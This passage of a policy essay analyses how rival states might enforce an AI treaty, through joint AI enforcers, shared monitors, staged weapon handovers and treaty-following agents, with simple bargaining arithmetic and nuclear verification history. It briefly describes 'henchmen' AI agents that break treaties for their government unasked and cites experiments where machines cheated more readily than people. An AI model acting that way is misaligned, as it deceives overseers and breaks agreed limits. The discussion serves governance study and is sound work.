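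The enforcer will therefore accept any loss up to the value of all the cooperation it expects in the future, which grows with the number of producers. If it values next year at 90% of this year, an enforcer with two producers will accept a loss of up to 18 times what it gets from one producer's cooperation in a year. With 20 producers contributing at the same level, it will accept up to 180 times that amount. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that an enforcer is worth having when the group is large or patient, or when punishment is effective. A small, impatient group that can punish only weakly does better without one. A treaty between two states is the smallest possible group, so the case for an enforcer depends more on patience and effective punishment.

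The threat of collapse can also stop the enforcer from robbing the producers, as long as they can see robbery as easily as a failure to punish. But this works only if the enforcer needs the producers. An AI enforcer might rely on both signatories for electricity, spare parts and chips, so a state that captured it would risk having its rival cut off supplies. If the capturing state could supply the enforcer alone, the threat would not deter it. The producers in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also cannot take over the enforcer, so the model shows how to make an enforcer punish violations without robbing the producers, but not how to stop a signatory from seizing it.

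### Can guardians guard one another?

If the enforcer needs a guard, that guard seems to need one too, and so on without end. Hurwicz answered this objection by having the guards watch one another in a circle. The first guard watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Every guard is watched, and none stands above the rest. Hurwicz added the condition that watching a guard must keep that guard honest.

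Governments do something similar when they divide their armed forces. According to De Bruin's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command, though the practice may have downsides. In one version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, enforcers can punish each other. An enforcer then has more to lose by neglecting its duty, so it will give up more to punish a shirker. But the model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else has done and that two players never cheat at once. Two enforcers plotting in secret would break both assumptions.

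A treaty between the United States and China would have only two parties. Even if each watched both the enforcer and the other state, only one state could respond if the other tried to capture the enforcer, and the attempt would be deterred only if the plotter feared that response. The two states were in the same position before they signed. The declining state's fading threat to fight would be no more frightening in a struggle over the enforcer.

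Still, it can help for two states to watch each other, because each has to watch only one installation instead of a whole country and might catch the other while the enforcer still works. If a capture takes months and the rival can see it happening, the plotter has a force of 1 against the rival's 1 and the enforcer's 2, so its chance of winning is 25%. If a capture takes an hour, the rival finds out when the plotter already has a force of 3, and the plotter's chance is 75%. How well two states can guard an enforcer therefore depends on how slow and visible they can make any attempt to take it over.

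Two guards also have trouble establishing the cause of an incident. Suppose the enforcer detects an attempt to alter its software, and each state blames the other. The innocent state knows that it did nothing, but it cannot rule out a technical fault or an outside hacker. The enforcer cannot decide between the accusations without other evidence. An independent third guard might have seen what happened. It could also settle disputes over the enforcer's orders. With only two parties, a quorum of one lets either act alone, and a quorum of two gives each a veto.

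Adding a third state would not by itself make capture less tempting. Suppose the states have equal forces, a plotter has disabled the enforcer, and the winner of the fight takes everything. With three states instead of two, a plotter fighting all the others has a 33% chance of winning instead of 50%. But its share of the deal also falls from a half to a third, which lowers its limit from 44% to 26% with *L* still at 0.1. Its chance is above its limit in both cases. Two of the three states could also join forces against the third.

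The third state would also have to be independent of the other two. If it relied on the United States for its defence, China would see two American guards and one Chinese one. Few countries are both strong enough to matter in such a fight and neutral enough for both sides to accept.

AI systems could also serve as the guards. The signatories could divide the enforcer into three AI systems that watch one another. The United States would build one, China would build another, and the two would build the third together. The enforcer could use force only if at least two of the systems agreed, so neither state's own system could block that state's punishment on its own. A plotter in either state would need to control both that state's system and the joint one. The two states would no longer have to trust a whole army, but both would have to trust the joint system. They would also need to know that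 the three systems had no shared fault that would let an attacker defeat them all with the same trick.

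## The case for sharing only the monitor and leaving force with the states

Two rival states that doubt they could guard a shared army can jointly run only the monitor, and each can keep its own weapons to punish a breach. A state that captured the monitor could blind it or feed it false evidence, but it would gain no weapons, and its rival would still have an army.

In the 11-year example, a state that seized an armed enforcer could take all ten remaining years of the prize, while a rising state that corrupted a monitor could at best grow unnoticed until it was strong enough to demand 8 of the 10. But if the states share only the monitor, punishment again depends on a state's willingness to fight, which fades as its rival grows. The proposals differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

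### Who watches and who punishes

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Any computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

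A Coalition Technical Body would track chips and check what they are doing. An Executive Council would sit above it, with two founding members, the United States and China, each able to veto the body's decisions. Either could ask to inspect a suspected site, but the council would have to agree unanimously. The inspected state would then have 24 hours to open the site, and it could reject individual inspectors.

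A violator on the council could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft gets around this by leaving each state free to investigate and act for itself. The United States and China would each run their own verification, using satellites and intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. A state that corrupted the technical body would still have to deceive its rival's intelligence services.

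Punishment would work the same way. Any signatory with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", which range from hacking to seizing chips and bombing data centres. The signatory should try sanctions first if there is time, and it must announce what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The other signatories promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews each action afterwards, but because its decisions need consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

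This arrangement has no central armed force to capture, and no violator can veto its own punishment. But a state could attack on weak or invented evidence without anyone else's approval. The promise not to retaliate is also the kind that rivals find hard to believe, since a government whose data centres have been attacked may not feel bound by it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) sets out Plan A, which would slow AI development instead of stopping it. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing, without a global regulator.

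Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a contributor to the project, explains how the checking would work. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them all to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. Even if a state hid the other 1.5% to build military AI, it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but according to the post, it should take only one or two years to develop.

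Plan A also gives each side a way to punish the other without a war. If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed, perhaps 10 or 100 times as many, and could race to superintelligence much faster. The plan would therefore let each side destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal, using a kill switch built into the chips. Alternatively, each country could build its new data centres in a third country near its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example, so that each side could destroy the other's without attacking the other's homeland.

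MIRI's researchers considered similar switches, as well as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They left both out of the draft because they wanted only minimal methods of deterrence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states can restrain each other even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that bids for AI dominance threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of its system, so they will sabotage the project before it is finished. The rivals might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then openly attack its power or cooling, and bomb the data centre only if all this failed.

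They argue that sabotage is the default because AI projects are hard to protect. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They also doubt that companies could keep out a superpower's spies without losing many of their researchers, because a sizeable share of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

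A shared monitor would make this standoff less dangerous. If each side could tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service, it would not have to sabotage both to be safe. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied. Human inspectors could not do this without learning secrets. They also mention "joint off-switches", but Hendrycks and his co-authors don't explain who would control them.

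### Agents that refuse to break the treaty

A state could also keep its own forces and build the treaty into them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that obey their government unless an order would breach a particular treaty. If the treaty capped AI training, an agent managing a government data centre would refuse to start a run above the cap. An agent in the armed forces would refuse to plan an attack that the treaty forbade.

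One obstacle to an agreement is that checking compliance usually means letting a rival's inspectors see military secrets. If the agreed limits are built into each state's AI agents, a state might need to show only that its agents are of the right kind, which could take fewer inspections.

The other obstacle is what the proposal calls "henchmen", agents so loyal to a government that they break its treaties for its benefit without being asked. The government could then deny responsibility, and its rival could not tell whether it was lying. Human officials pose the same problem, but they may refuse, leak the order or fear prosecution. In experiments the proposal cites, machines went along with requests to cheat much more often than people did. A government that meant to keep a treaty would therefore struggle to prove it unless its agents were unable to break the treaty.

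*Treaty-Following AI* also suggests a way to help secure promises that a leading state might abandon as it pulls ahead, such as a promise to share the wealth that AI creates. Agents that had to carry out the sharing could make the promise almost irrevocable.

However, the state still owns the agents. It could retrain them, keep a second set that followed no treaty, or give the forbidden job to people. Hackers could also hijack the agents. A government that wants to remove the limits from its own agents only has to get past its own officials, whereas capturing a joint enforcer means getting past a rival's guards. But the government would gain control only of its own forces.

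The protection probably depends on how long a government would take to replace its agents and whether the rival would notice. If agents ran most of a country's army and economy, replacing them all might take months and be hard to hide. If they did only a few jobs, the government could work around them in days. Rivals would need a shared monitor to tell which was true. They would also have to agree on how an agent should read an unclear clause.

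### What a report is worth in the 11-year example

In the second year, the rising state can break the deal openly by demanding 8 of the remaining 10. The declining state would then learn nothing new from a monitor, and it would give in because war is worth only 2 to it.

The monitor's report is more useful if the rising state can get stronger only by secretly breaking a cap. Suppose that ten years of the prize remain and that the cap, while both sides respect it, keeps the declining state's chance of winning a war at 60%. If the rising state cheats undetected, it gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get by complying. If the monitor catches it, the declining state goes to war at once, with whatever chance of winning it still has. This threat is believable as long as that chance is above 30%, because war is then worth more to the declining state than the 2 it would get by waiting.

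The rising state will comply if cheating is worth no more than 5 on average. When the report comes early enough for the declining state to have its full 60% chance, a war is worth 3 to the rising state. If the monitor catches a share *d* of breaches, cheating is worth 3*d* + 8(1 − *d*), which is no more than 5 if *d* is at least 60%. Later reports have to be more reliable:

| Declining state's chance of winning when the report arrives | Value of war to the declining state | Value of war to the rising state | Share of breaches the monitor must catch |
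|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 50% | 4 | 4 | 75% |
| 40% | 3 | 5 | 100% |
| 35% | 2.5 | 5.5 | No share is enough |

If the declining state's chance of winning has fallen to 35% by the time a breach is detected, it would still rather fight than wait. But the rising state would rather have a war than keep the deal, and even a perfectly accurate monitor could not deter it. So the monitor has to detect breaches early as well as accurately, and how early depends on how quickly a breach turns into military strength.

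With AI, the warning time may shrink. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a system of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a system that took 10^24 operations to train when the states signed would take fewer than 10^22 a little over four years later, too few to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. But it acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI, and that this would be hard to detect.

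The rising state may also get stronger without breaking any rule. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. A monitor that looked only for illegal training runs would find no violation. Plan A tries to deal with this by capping economic growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on computing power. That might keep the shift in power small enough for peace under Powell's rule, but each government would have to let its rival audit a large part of its economy.

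### Whether sabotage can replace an enforcer

Supporters of national enforcement can reply that the example exaggerates how helpless the weaker state is. It assumes that the weaker state can punish only by going to war, and that its threat weakens as its chance of winning falls. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that large AI projects will stay easy to attack, a state that would lose a war could still stop its rival from building superintelligence by wrecking its data centres.

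Both sides would also lose less from sabotage than from war, which makes the threat easier to believe. Suppose each side loses 0.5 from sabotage, which brings the rising state back under the cap, so that each gets 4.5 over the remaining years. If the monitor's report arrives while each side has an even chance of winning a war, both prefer sabotage to war, which would give each 4. But sabotage is a milder punishment, so the monitor would have to catch about 86% of breaches instead of 75% to deter cheating. It would have to catch even more if the cheat could rebuild in secret and try again.

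Plan A's kill switches could also deter an open breach. If the rising state owes its extra strength to chips it has installed since the deal, its rival can turn them off, which returns the rival's chance of winning to 60%. War is then worth 3 instead of 6 to the rising state, which can no longer back up a demand for 8.

The rising state would therefore gain 3 by secretly removing the kill switch from the chips, which it keeps on its own territory. Putting the data centres in a third country would make this harder, but then both rivals would have to trust the host. Turning off the chips also would not undo what they had already done, such as designing a new weapon.

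Rivals have to sabotage a rising state's project before that state can protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that superintelligence might make it possible to find nuclear submarines or shoot down most missiles. A state with these abilities could ignore both the monitor's report and the threat of force behind it. Its rivals therefore have to act on early signs, when it is still unclear whether a project is dangerous, because proof may come too late. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting the thresholds for action among the problems that have no purely technical answer.

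Covert sabotage can delay a project without deterring the government behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide. A government that blames bad luck for its failed training run has not learned that its rival will enforce the limits. A government might also blame its rival for a real accident. To deter anyone, sabotage has to be recognisable as punishment, which makes retaliation more likely.

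The precedents in MIRI's draft mostly involve strong states acting against weaker ones. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in 1998 a bombing campaign aimed to reduce Iraq's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. Neither target could do the same to its attacker. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and continued its programme despite the sanctions that followed. We can learn little from these cases about whether China would bomb American data centres, or the United States Chinese ones, over a breach it might not be sure of. The nuclear standoff is a closer comparison, and it did keep two superpowers from attacking each other, but each was deterring an attack on itself, not a training run inside its rival's borders.

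Sharing only the monitor is therefore strongest when the breach is slow and hidden and the violator remains vulnerable. Plan A relies on those conditions for about a decade and is designed not to need them for much longer. Astral Codex Ten notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after its suspension in 2023, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A would use the decade to solve alignment. Around 2040, governments would then hand over some of their control of force by giving AI systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make policy, but a system that controlled the missiles would refuse to fire them for someone staging a coup.

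### How far governments have gone

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have agreed to no limits that a monitor could check. Axios and Reuters reported in September 2026 that, after President Trump met President Xi, the American government announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

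MIRI's draft includes a sequence of steps to compare this with. The two governments would first make a joint declaration and start sharing information, then set up secure lines between their AI and cybersecurity officials and tell each other about large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check each other's chip use. The two governments had already agreed in 2024 to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. The new channel resembles the secure lines, but neither government has opened its data centres to the other's inspectors, which even the weakest version of a shared monitor would require.

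IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The preparation would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on punishment, because verification equipment takes time to build. Plan A's supporters put the initial cost at a few billion dollars and the later cost at 0.1% to 1% of the price of each new data centre. That is small compared with the cost of the chips, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

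Political will is a bigger obstacle, because both sides would have to give something up. The later conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that under its plan the United States would give up its technological lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian rule. The paper still favors the plan over a race that it argues could end in human extinction, but a government that thinks extinction unlikely has much less reason to accept these losses and risks.

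Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at between 5% and 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that would probably not listen. He now thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that Chinese companies build largely on American advances, so slowing American companies would slow both. If he is right, the United States could start before it trusts China, but it would still need a way to check that China had followed.

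## Whether power can be handed over without giving either side an opening

A joint enforcer needs weapons, and would most likely get them from the signatories' own forces. As the signatories hand them over, each grows weaker, while the enforcer may still be too weak to protect anyone. A state that withheld its share, or attacked while its rival's weapons were in transit, might win a war it would not have risked before.

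The oldest worked-out scheme for avoiding such an opening is for two AI systems, not two states. Dai (2008), in the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on the cost of monitoring a large firm's managers, who have interests of their own.

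Dai thought that two AI systems could merge without that last burden. They would build a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then give it all their information and property. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the new system would choose a plan worth 7 to each, which scores 7, over one worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second, which scores 6. Each original system would need to check only once, during construction, that the new one had the agreed goal. Dai expected this to be much easier than finding out what program an existing system is running. If so, any society of AI systems might end up merging into one.

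### What happens if one side holds back

People who took up the idea in 2009 called the technique secure joint construction. They also saw that whichever side transfers power first is vulnerable. Agreeing to transfer it at the same time doesn't solve this, because either side can fail to do so. Their solution was a fallback rule that the two sides write into the new system before they give it anything.

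The two original systems, A and B, can each transfer their resources to a new one, C. If both transfer, C carries out the deal. If only A transfers, C uses A's resources exactly as A would have, so B faces the same opponent as before. If only B transfers, C acts as B would have. If neither transfers, C has nothing and neither side's position changes.

The table applies this to the 11-year example, with A as the declining state and B as the rising one. Without a deal, they fight in the first year, which is worth 5.6 to A and 3.4 to B.

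| | B transfers | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | C carries out the deal: A gets 6, B gets 5 | C acts as A: A gets 5.6, B gets 3.4 |
| A holds back | C acts as B: A gets 5.6, B gets 3.4 | Nothing changes: A gets 5.6, B gets 3.4 |

A gets 6 if both sides transfer and 5.6 if either holds back. B gets 5 if both transfer and 3.4 otherwise. Neither side can lose by transferring, so neither has to trust the other to go through with it. The rule only requires a deal that gives each side more than it would have had otherwise, and it leaves finding that deal to bargaining.

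A harsher fallback could enforce more deals. Suppose each side submits a joint plan and a punishment, and the punishments take effect unless the plans match. Any outcome can then hold as long as it gives each side at least what it could secure however hard the other tried to hurt it. If A could hold B down to 2 in the example, B would have to accept a deal that gave it barely more than 2. But a harsh fallback would punish an honest party if a storm or a software fault delayed its transfer, so going back to where they started seems much safer for rival states.

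The rule also assumes that both sides can verify how C is built, since a C that secretly favoured B would do so in every row of the table. It assumes that neither side has hidden reserves. If B transfers only some of its forces and hides the rest, C will treat both sides as having complied and carry out the deal, while B can still fight. Finally, it assumes that the resources can be transferred. An American promise to defend Japan, for example, is made to a third country, which may not want a machine to take over the commitment.

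If A is a program, C could copy it and so act as A would have. States have a further difficulty because a government can't be copied. The nearest equivalent would be to give A its weapons back, but that takes time, and A might need them at once.

### How large one step can be

In this example, with invented figures, each state has a force of 1 and sends some of it to the enforcer. Nobody can use a weapon in transit. The remaining prize is worth 1, the deal gives each state half, and a war costs each side 0.1. A side's chance of winning is its share of all the forces in the fight.

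If A sends everything at once and B sends nothing, B has won. If A sends half, B's chance of winning is 67%, so attacking is worth 0.57 to B, more than the 0.5 it gets from the deal. If A sends a tenth, B's chance is 53%, and attacking is worth 0.43. B will keep to the deal as long as A's first instalment is less than a third of its force.

The rule about sudden shifts in power from the 11-year example also applies to this example. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) states that rule for bargaining in general. A handover shifts a lot of power in total, so the states have to spread it over enough steps that no single shift exceeds what they save by not fighting.

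The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) proposed such a process, a treaty that would have disarmed every country in three stages, leaving each with only the forces it needed to keep order at home. In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would cut every major category of weapon by 30%, a tenth of the original stock each year. The second stage would take three more years and halve what remained, and the third would remove the rest.

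In the first part of each year, states would place the weapons due for elimination in depots under international supervision. They would then destroy the weapons or convert them to peaceful uses. This works a little like the fallback rule, because for a few months a state could in principle still take its weapons back if its rival had deposited none.

The 1962 outline would have given the United Nations a peace force in the second stage and brought it to full strength in the third. An earlier American programme, *Freedom From War* (1961), explained why such a force had to grow as national arms shrank: "Nations are unlikely to shed their means of self-protection" without another way to stay safe. Yet under the 1962 outline, both superpowers would have given up 30% of their weapons before the force existed, relying until then on the 70% they still had.

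### Ten steps

Suppose the two states each start with one unit of force and transfer all of it to the enforcer in ten equal steps. At each step, each state loses 0.1 units and the enforcer gains 0.2.

| After step | Each state's force | Enforcer's force | Enforcer plus one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

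After step three, a state that breaks the treaty still has more force than the enforcer, 0.7 against 0.6. Once both states have delivered their fourth instalments, the enforcer has 0.8 against the state's 0.6 and can overpower it alone from then on. If one state withholds its fourth instalment while the other delivers, that state and the enforcer are level at 0.7 each.

Until then, the other signatory must be able and willing to respond to a breach. If it fights alongside the enforcer after step one, the cheat has 0.9 units of power against their 1.1 and a 45% chance of winning. Attacking is then worth 0.35, less than keeping the deal. If the other signatory stays out, the cheat faces only the enforcer's 0.2 and has an 82% chance of winning. So for the first three steps the treaty still depends on a rival's threat to fight, as it would with a shared monitor, and that threat weakens if one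 side pulls ahead.

The last column of the table also shows what a state would have if it captured the enforcer. After step one, the captor would have 1.1 against its rival's 0.9, and attacking would still not be worthwhile. After step seven, it would have 1.7 against 0.3. Each step therefore makes it less dangerous for a state to break the treaty openly and more dangerous for one to take over the enforcer secretly. Stopping the handover after step five or six would leave the enforcer stronger than either state, and each state would still have something to fight with if it lost control of the enforcer.

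The states could also destroy weapons instead of transferring them, as the 1962 outline proposed. After its second stage, each superpower would have had 35% of its original forces, so a peace force of slightly more than 0.35 could have defeated either one. That is less than half of the 0.8 that the enforcer holds after step four, and there is less to gain by seizing a smaller enforcer. But reaching that point would have taken six years.

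### Cheating, growth and unequal forces

A state can upset this arithmetic without attacking anyone, by building new weapons. If it adds 0.05 in each step, it still has 0.8 after step four, the same as the enforcer, and the enforcer does not get ahead until step five. To prevent this, the 1962 outline limited production and required a state to destroy an extra weapon for every new one it built. For large aircraft and longer-range missiles, it counted destructive power as well as numbers, so that a state could not replace many old missiles with a few more powerful ones.

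Hidden weapons matter more as the handover goes on. At the start, a state with a secret reserve of 0.2 has 1.2 against its rival's 1, and a 55% chance of winning. After step eight, it has 0.4 against 0.2, and a 67% chance if somebody has switched the enforcer off. After step ten, the rival has nothing left. A working enforcer with a force of 2 would easily defeat a reserve of 0.2, so the reserve is useful mainly to a state that can also disable the enforcer.

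For this reason, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted inspection to expand along with disarmament. It suggested that each country divide its territory into zones and report how many weapons were in each. The other side would pick a zone, and the owner would have to reveal exactly where everything in it was. If there were ten zones and three were open by the end of the first stage, inspectors would have a 30% chance of having searched the one with a secret stockpile. Every zone would be open by the end of the process. This lets a state keep most of its secrets while it still has most of its weapons to protect, but the early steps depend on weak inspection.

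Giving up power in equal steps is fair only if both sides start with equal forces. If A has 1 unit of force and B has 0.8, and each gives up 0.1 at a time, A's chance of beating B rises from 56% to 75% after seven steps. If each instead gives up 10% of what it started with at each step, the odds between them stay the same. The 1962 outline cut weapons by percentages. Percentage cuts still don't settle which weapons count as equivalent, and a state that thinks it is losing ground may demand better terms before it takes the next step.

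Fearon studied bargaining between rivals over things that themselves bring power, such as territory. If a small gain greatly shifts the military odds, the weaker state keeps making concessions until little or nothing is left of it, but if the odds are less sensitive, the concessions lead to a stable balance. A handover between states with surprise weapons looks more like the first case. The states should therefore fix its terms before it begins, because a state that can reopen them halfway can use every small lead to get a larger one.

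Speed may be the biggest obstacle. In the 11-year example, the declining state's chance of winning drops from 60% to 30% in a year, but at one step a year, the enforcer would need four years to become stronger than a cheating state. The states would have to complete a step every three months, or cap the rising state's growth until the enforcer was ready, with a shared monitor watching the cap. They might save time by leaving the weapons where they are and giving the enforcer the codes that control them. But a state might then be able to take back weapons on its own soil, so the transfer would depend on how secure the locks were.

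### Would the handover start a war?

Critics object that a government facing a rival's superintelligence may find the risk of losing intolerable and attack before any deal takes effect. A planned handover could make an early attack more tempting, because a state that suspects its partner of cheating has its best chance to attack before the enforcer becomes stronger than it is. A country left out of the treaty has the same reason to act early. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), crediting Powell, explain that when striking first brings an advantage, a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, which has the same effect as a large, rapid shift in power.

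Supporters reply that high stakes also push governments to settle. A state about to fall hopelessly behind will bargain while it can still make threats, and the leading state would rather share power than be attacked.

A simple condition shows when each side is right. Let the prize be worth *S*, let the deal give each state half, and let a war cost each side *c*. A state that strikes first and wins with probability *p* does better than the deal if:

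*p* > 1/2 + *c*/*S*

If the prize is worth 10 and each side would lose 1 in a war, a state needs more than a 60% chance of winning to prefer attacking to settling. If the prize grows to 100 and the losses stay at 1, a 52% chance is enough, which supports the critics. If each side would lose 30, the state needs more than 80%, which supports the reply. Higher stakes by themselves make a first strike more tempting, and they favour a settlement only if war also becomes more destructive.

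A government's attitude to risk also affects whether it would start a war. In the Forethought example, where each government values every tenfold increase in resources equally, a government would take an even split rather than fight for everything unless it was at least 92% sure of winning, even if the war did no damage. Such leaders would be very hard to tempt into attacking. Critics can answer that they would also be easy to frighten, because being attacked first is the outcome they most want to avoid.

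Fear of attack can be enough to start a war that neither state wants. Suppose the side that strikes first wins 55% of the time, the prize is worth 1 and a war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Striking first is then worth 0.45 and the deal 0.5, so neither state wants to attack. But a state that is attacked first gets only 0.35. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is about to strike, it does better to strike now. A late shipment or an unexplained fault in the enforcer could make it think so. The United States and China would therefore want their new channel for AI incidents to be in operation well before the first weapons moved.

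The order in which weapons change hands can also make a first strike less attractive. The signatories could hand over the weapons best suited to a surprise attack first and those hardest to destroy, such as missiles on submarines, last. The 1962 outline would have cut both kinds at the same rate. None of this helps if advanced AI lets a state strike first with little loss to itself, for example by disabling the other's forces with a cyberattack. With *c* close to zero, any advantage from going first is enough to make a strike worthwhile, and the critics' objection is very strong.

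### When only two blocs are left

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge. They could change themselves to pursue a common goal, if someone they all trusted checked that each had really done so. Groups could combine this way until only two were left, and he asked who would then be the trusted third party. The United States and China are in much the same position, since neither can merge with the other or prove that it has rewritten its own intentions.

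A joint enforcer is meant to act as a third party between the states, but it cannot supervise the handover that creates it. The states have to manage without it until about the fourth step. They can watch each other's depots, keep each step small and rely on the forces they still have, but they have no one to settle disagreements over the facts. The 1962 outline allowed each new stage to begin only after a finding that everyone had completed the last one. If two blocs must both agree to that finding, either can stop the process. Washington and Moscow had already disagreed about the order and timing of stages in the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

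A stalled handover is much less dangerous than a broken one. If equal states stop after step two, each has a power of 0.8, so the odds between them haven't changed. If they stop after step six, the enforcer is strong enough to do its job.

The states could also use a neutral country that they only partly trust, which would hold each instalment until both had arrived and then pass them on to the enforcer. With ten steps, the country would never hold more than 0.2. If it betrayed A at the first step and gave everything it held to B, B would have 1.1 against A's 0.9 and a 55% chance of winning. Attacking would then be worth 0.45 to B, which is less than the deal. If both states had handed over everything at once, the same betrayal would have guaranteed B's victory.

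## Whether rivals can trust a device they build together

A handover is safe only if the machine that receives the weapons is safe, and each state would have to trust that machine even though its rival helped to build it. No rival states have ever built an armed machine together. The closest experience comes from nuclear disarmament, where scientists have tried to build a much simpler instrument to show an inspector whether a sealed container holds a real warhead. Scientists know how to detect a warhead, but Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed thirty years of this work and found no instrument that both a warhead's owner and a foreign inspector would accept, because neither side trusted the electronics.

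### What each side needs to know

Nuclear weapons give off gamma rays and neutrons in a pattern that depends on the kind, amount and arrangement of the material inside. An instrument can identify a warhead by this pattern, but an inspector who saw the full measurements could work out secrets of its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a closed system that takes the measurements, analyses them and shows only whether the object passed, often with a green or red light.

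The inspector must be sure that the green light depends on what is in the container, and that the host (the state that owns the warhead) has not hidden a switch that turns it on. Engineers call this check authentication. The host must be sure that the device cannot leak the measurements, by design or through a malfunction, and this check is called certification.

Each side's access to the device weakens the other's trust in it. The inspector suspects a hidden switch if the host builds it, and the host suspects a hidden transmitter if the inspector does. After a measurement, the inspector wants to take the device apart, but the host refuses because the memory may still hold secret information about the warhead.

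In the early 2000s, Russian inspectors visiting the United States saw a green light that was supposed to confirm that some weapon components were real. Alex Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on disarmament, recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019) that one inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. The Americans owned the components, had built the detector and controlled the room, so the light gave the Russians no evidence that the components were real.

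### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, worked on a way to put material from dismantled weapons under permanent monitoring by the agency. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes the choices they made.

The partners decided to accept secret forms of plutonium without trying to prove that the objects were warheads or parts of them, because proving it would have put more secrets at risk. The instrument, behind an information barrier, would check that plutonium was present, that it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is typical of weapons, and that its mass was above an agreed minimum. A state could pass this test with plutonium that had never been in a bomb, so the test could show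 that a state had given up weapons material but not that a particular warhead was gone.

The partners also considered how the IAEA could be sure that nobody had tampered with the instrument. The agency could build it and let the two states review it, but a review might take 18 months. The partners preferred to have the states build several copies, so that the agency could take some away to examine and keep the rest under seal.

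Suppose, using invented figures, that a state supplies ten copies. The inspectors take apart three chosen at random, then use one of the other seven, also chosen at random. A state that rigs one copy has a 30% chance of being caught and a 10% chance that the inspectors end up using the rigged one. Rigging two copies raises these chances to 53% and 13%, and rigging more doesn't improve the state's odds of success. These odds hold only if the inspectors would recognise a rigged copy when they took it apart. If every copy had the same flaw and they could not see it, examining more copies would not help.

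The project ended before anyone could find out whether Russia and the United States would rely on such an instrument. The Americans wanted to submit whole plutonium cores for inspection, while the Russians wanted to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. A separate agreement on surplus plutonium in 2000 drew attention away from the project. By November 2001 the two countries were close to a model verification agreement, but the Bush and Putin administrations had little interest in it. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that they decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

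The project's technical group reported that it had found no technical obstacle to inspections, but it had not settled how inspectors would authenticate the equipment or what would happen if a reading looked wrong. Scientists demonstrated a prototype of the plutonium instrument in 2009, but by then there was no agreement under which to use it.

### Britain and Norway try a joint design

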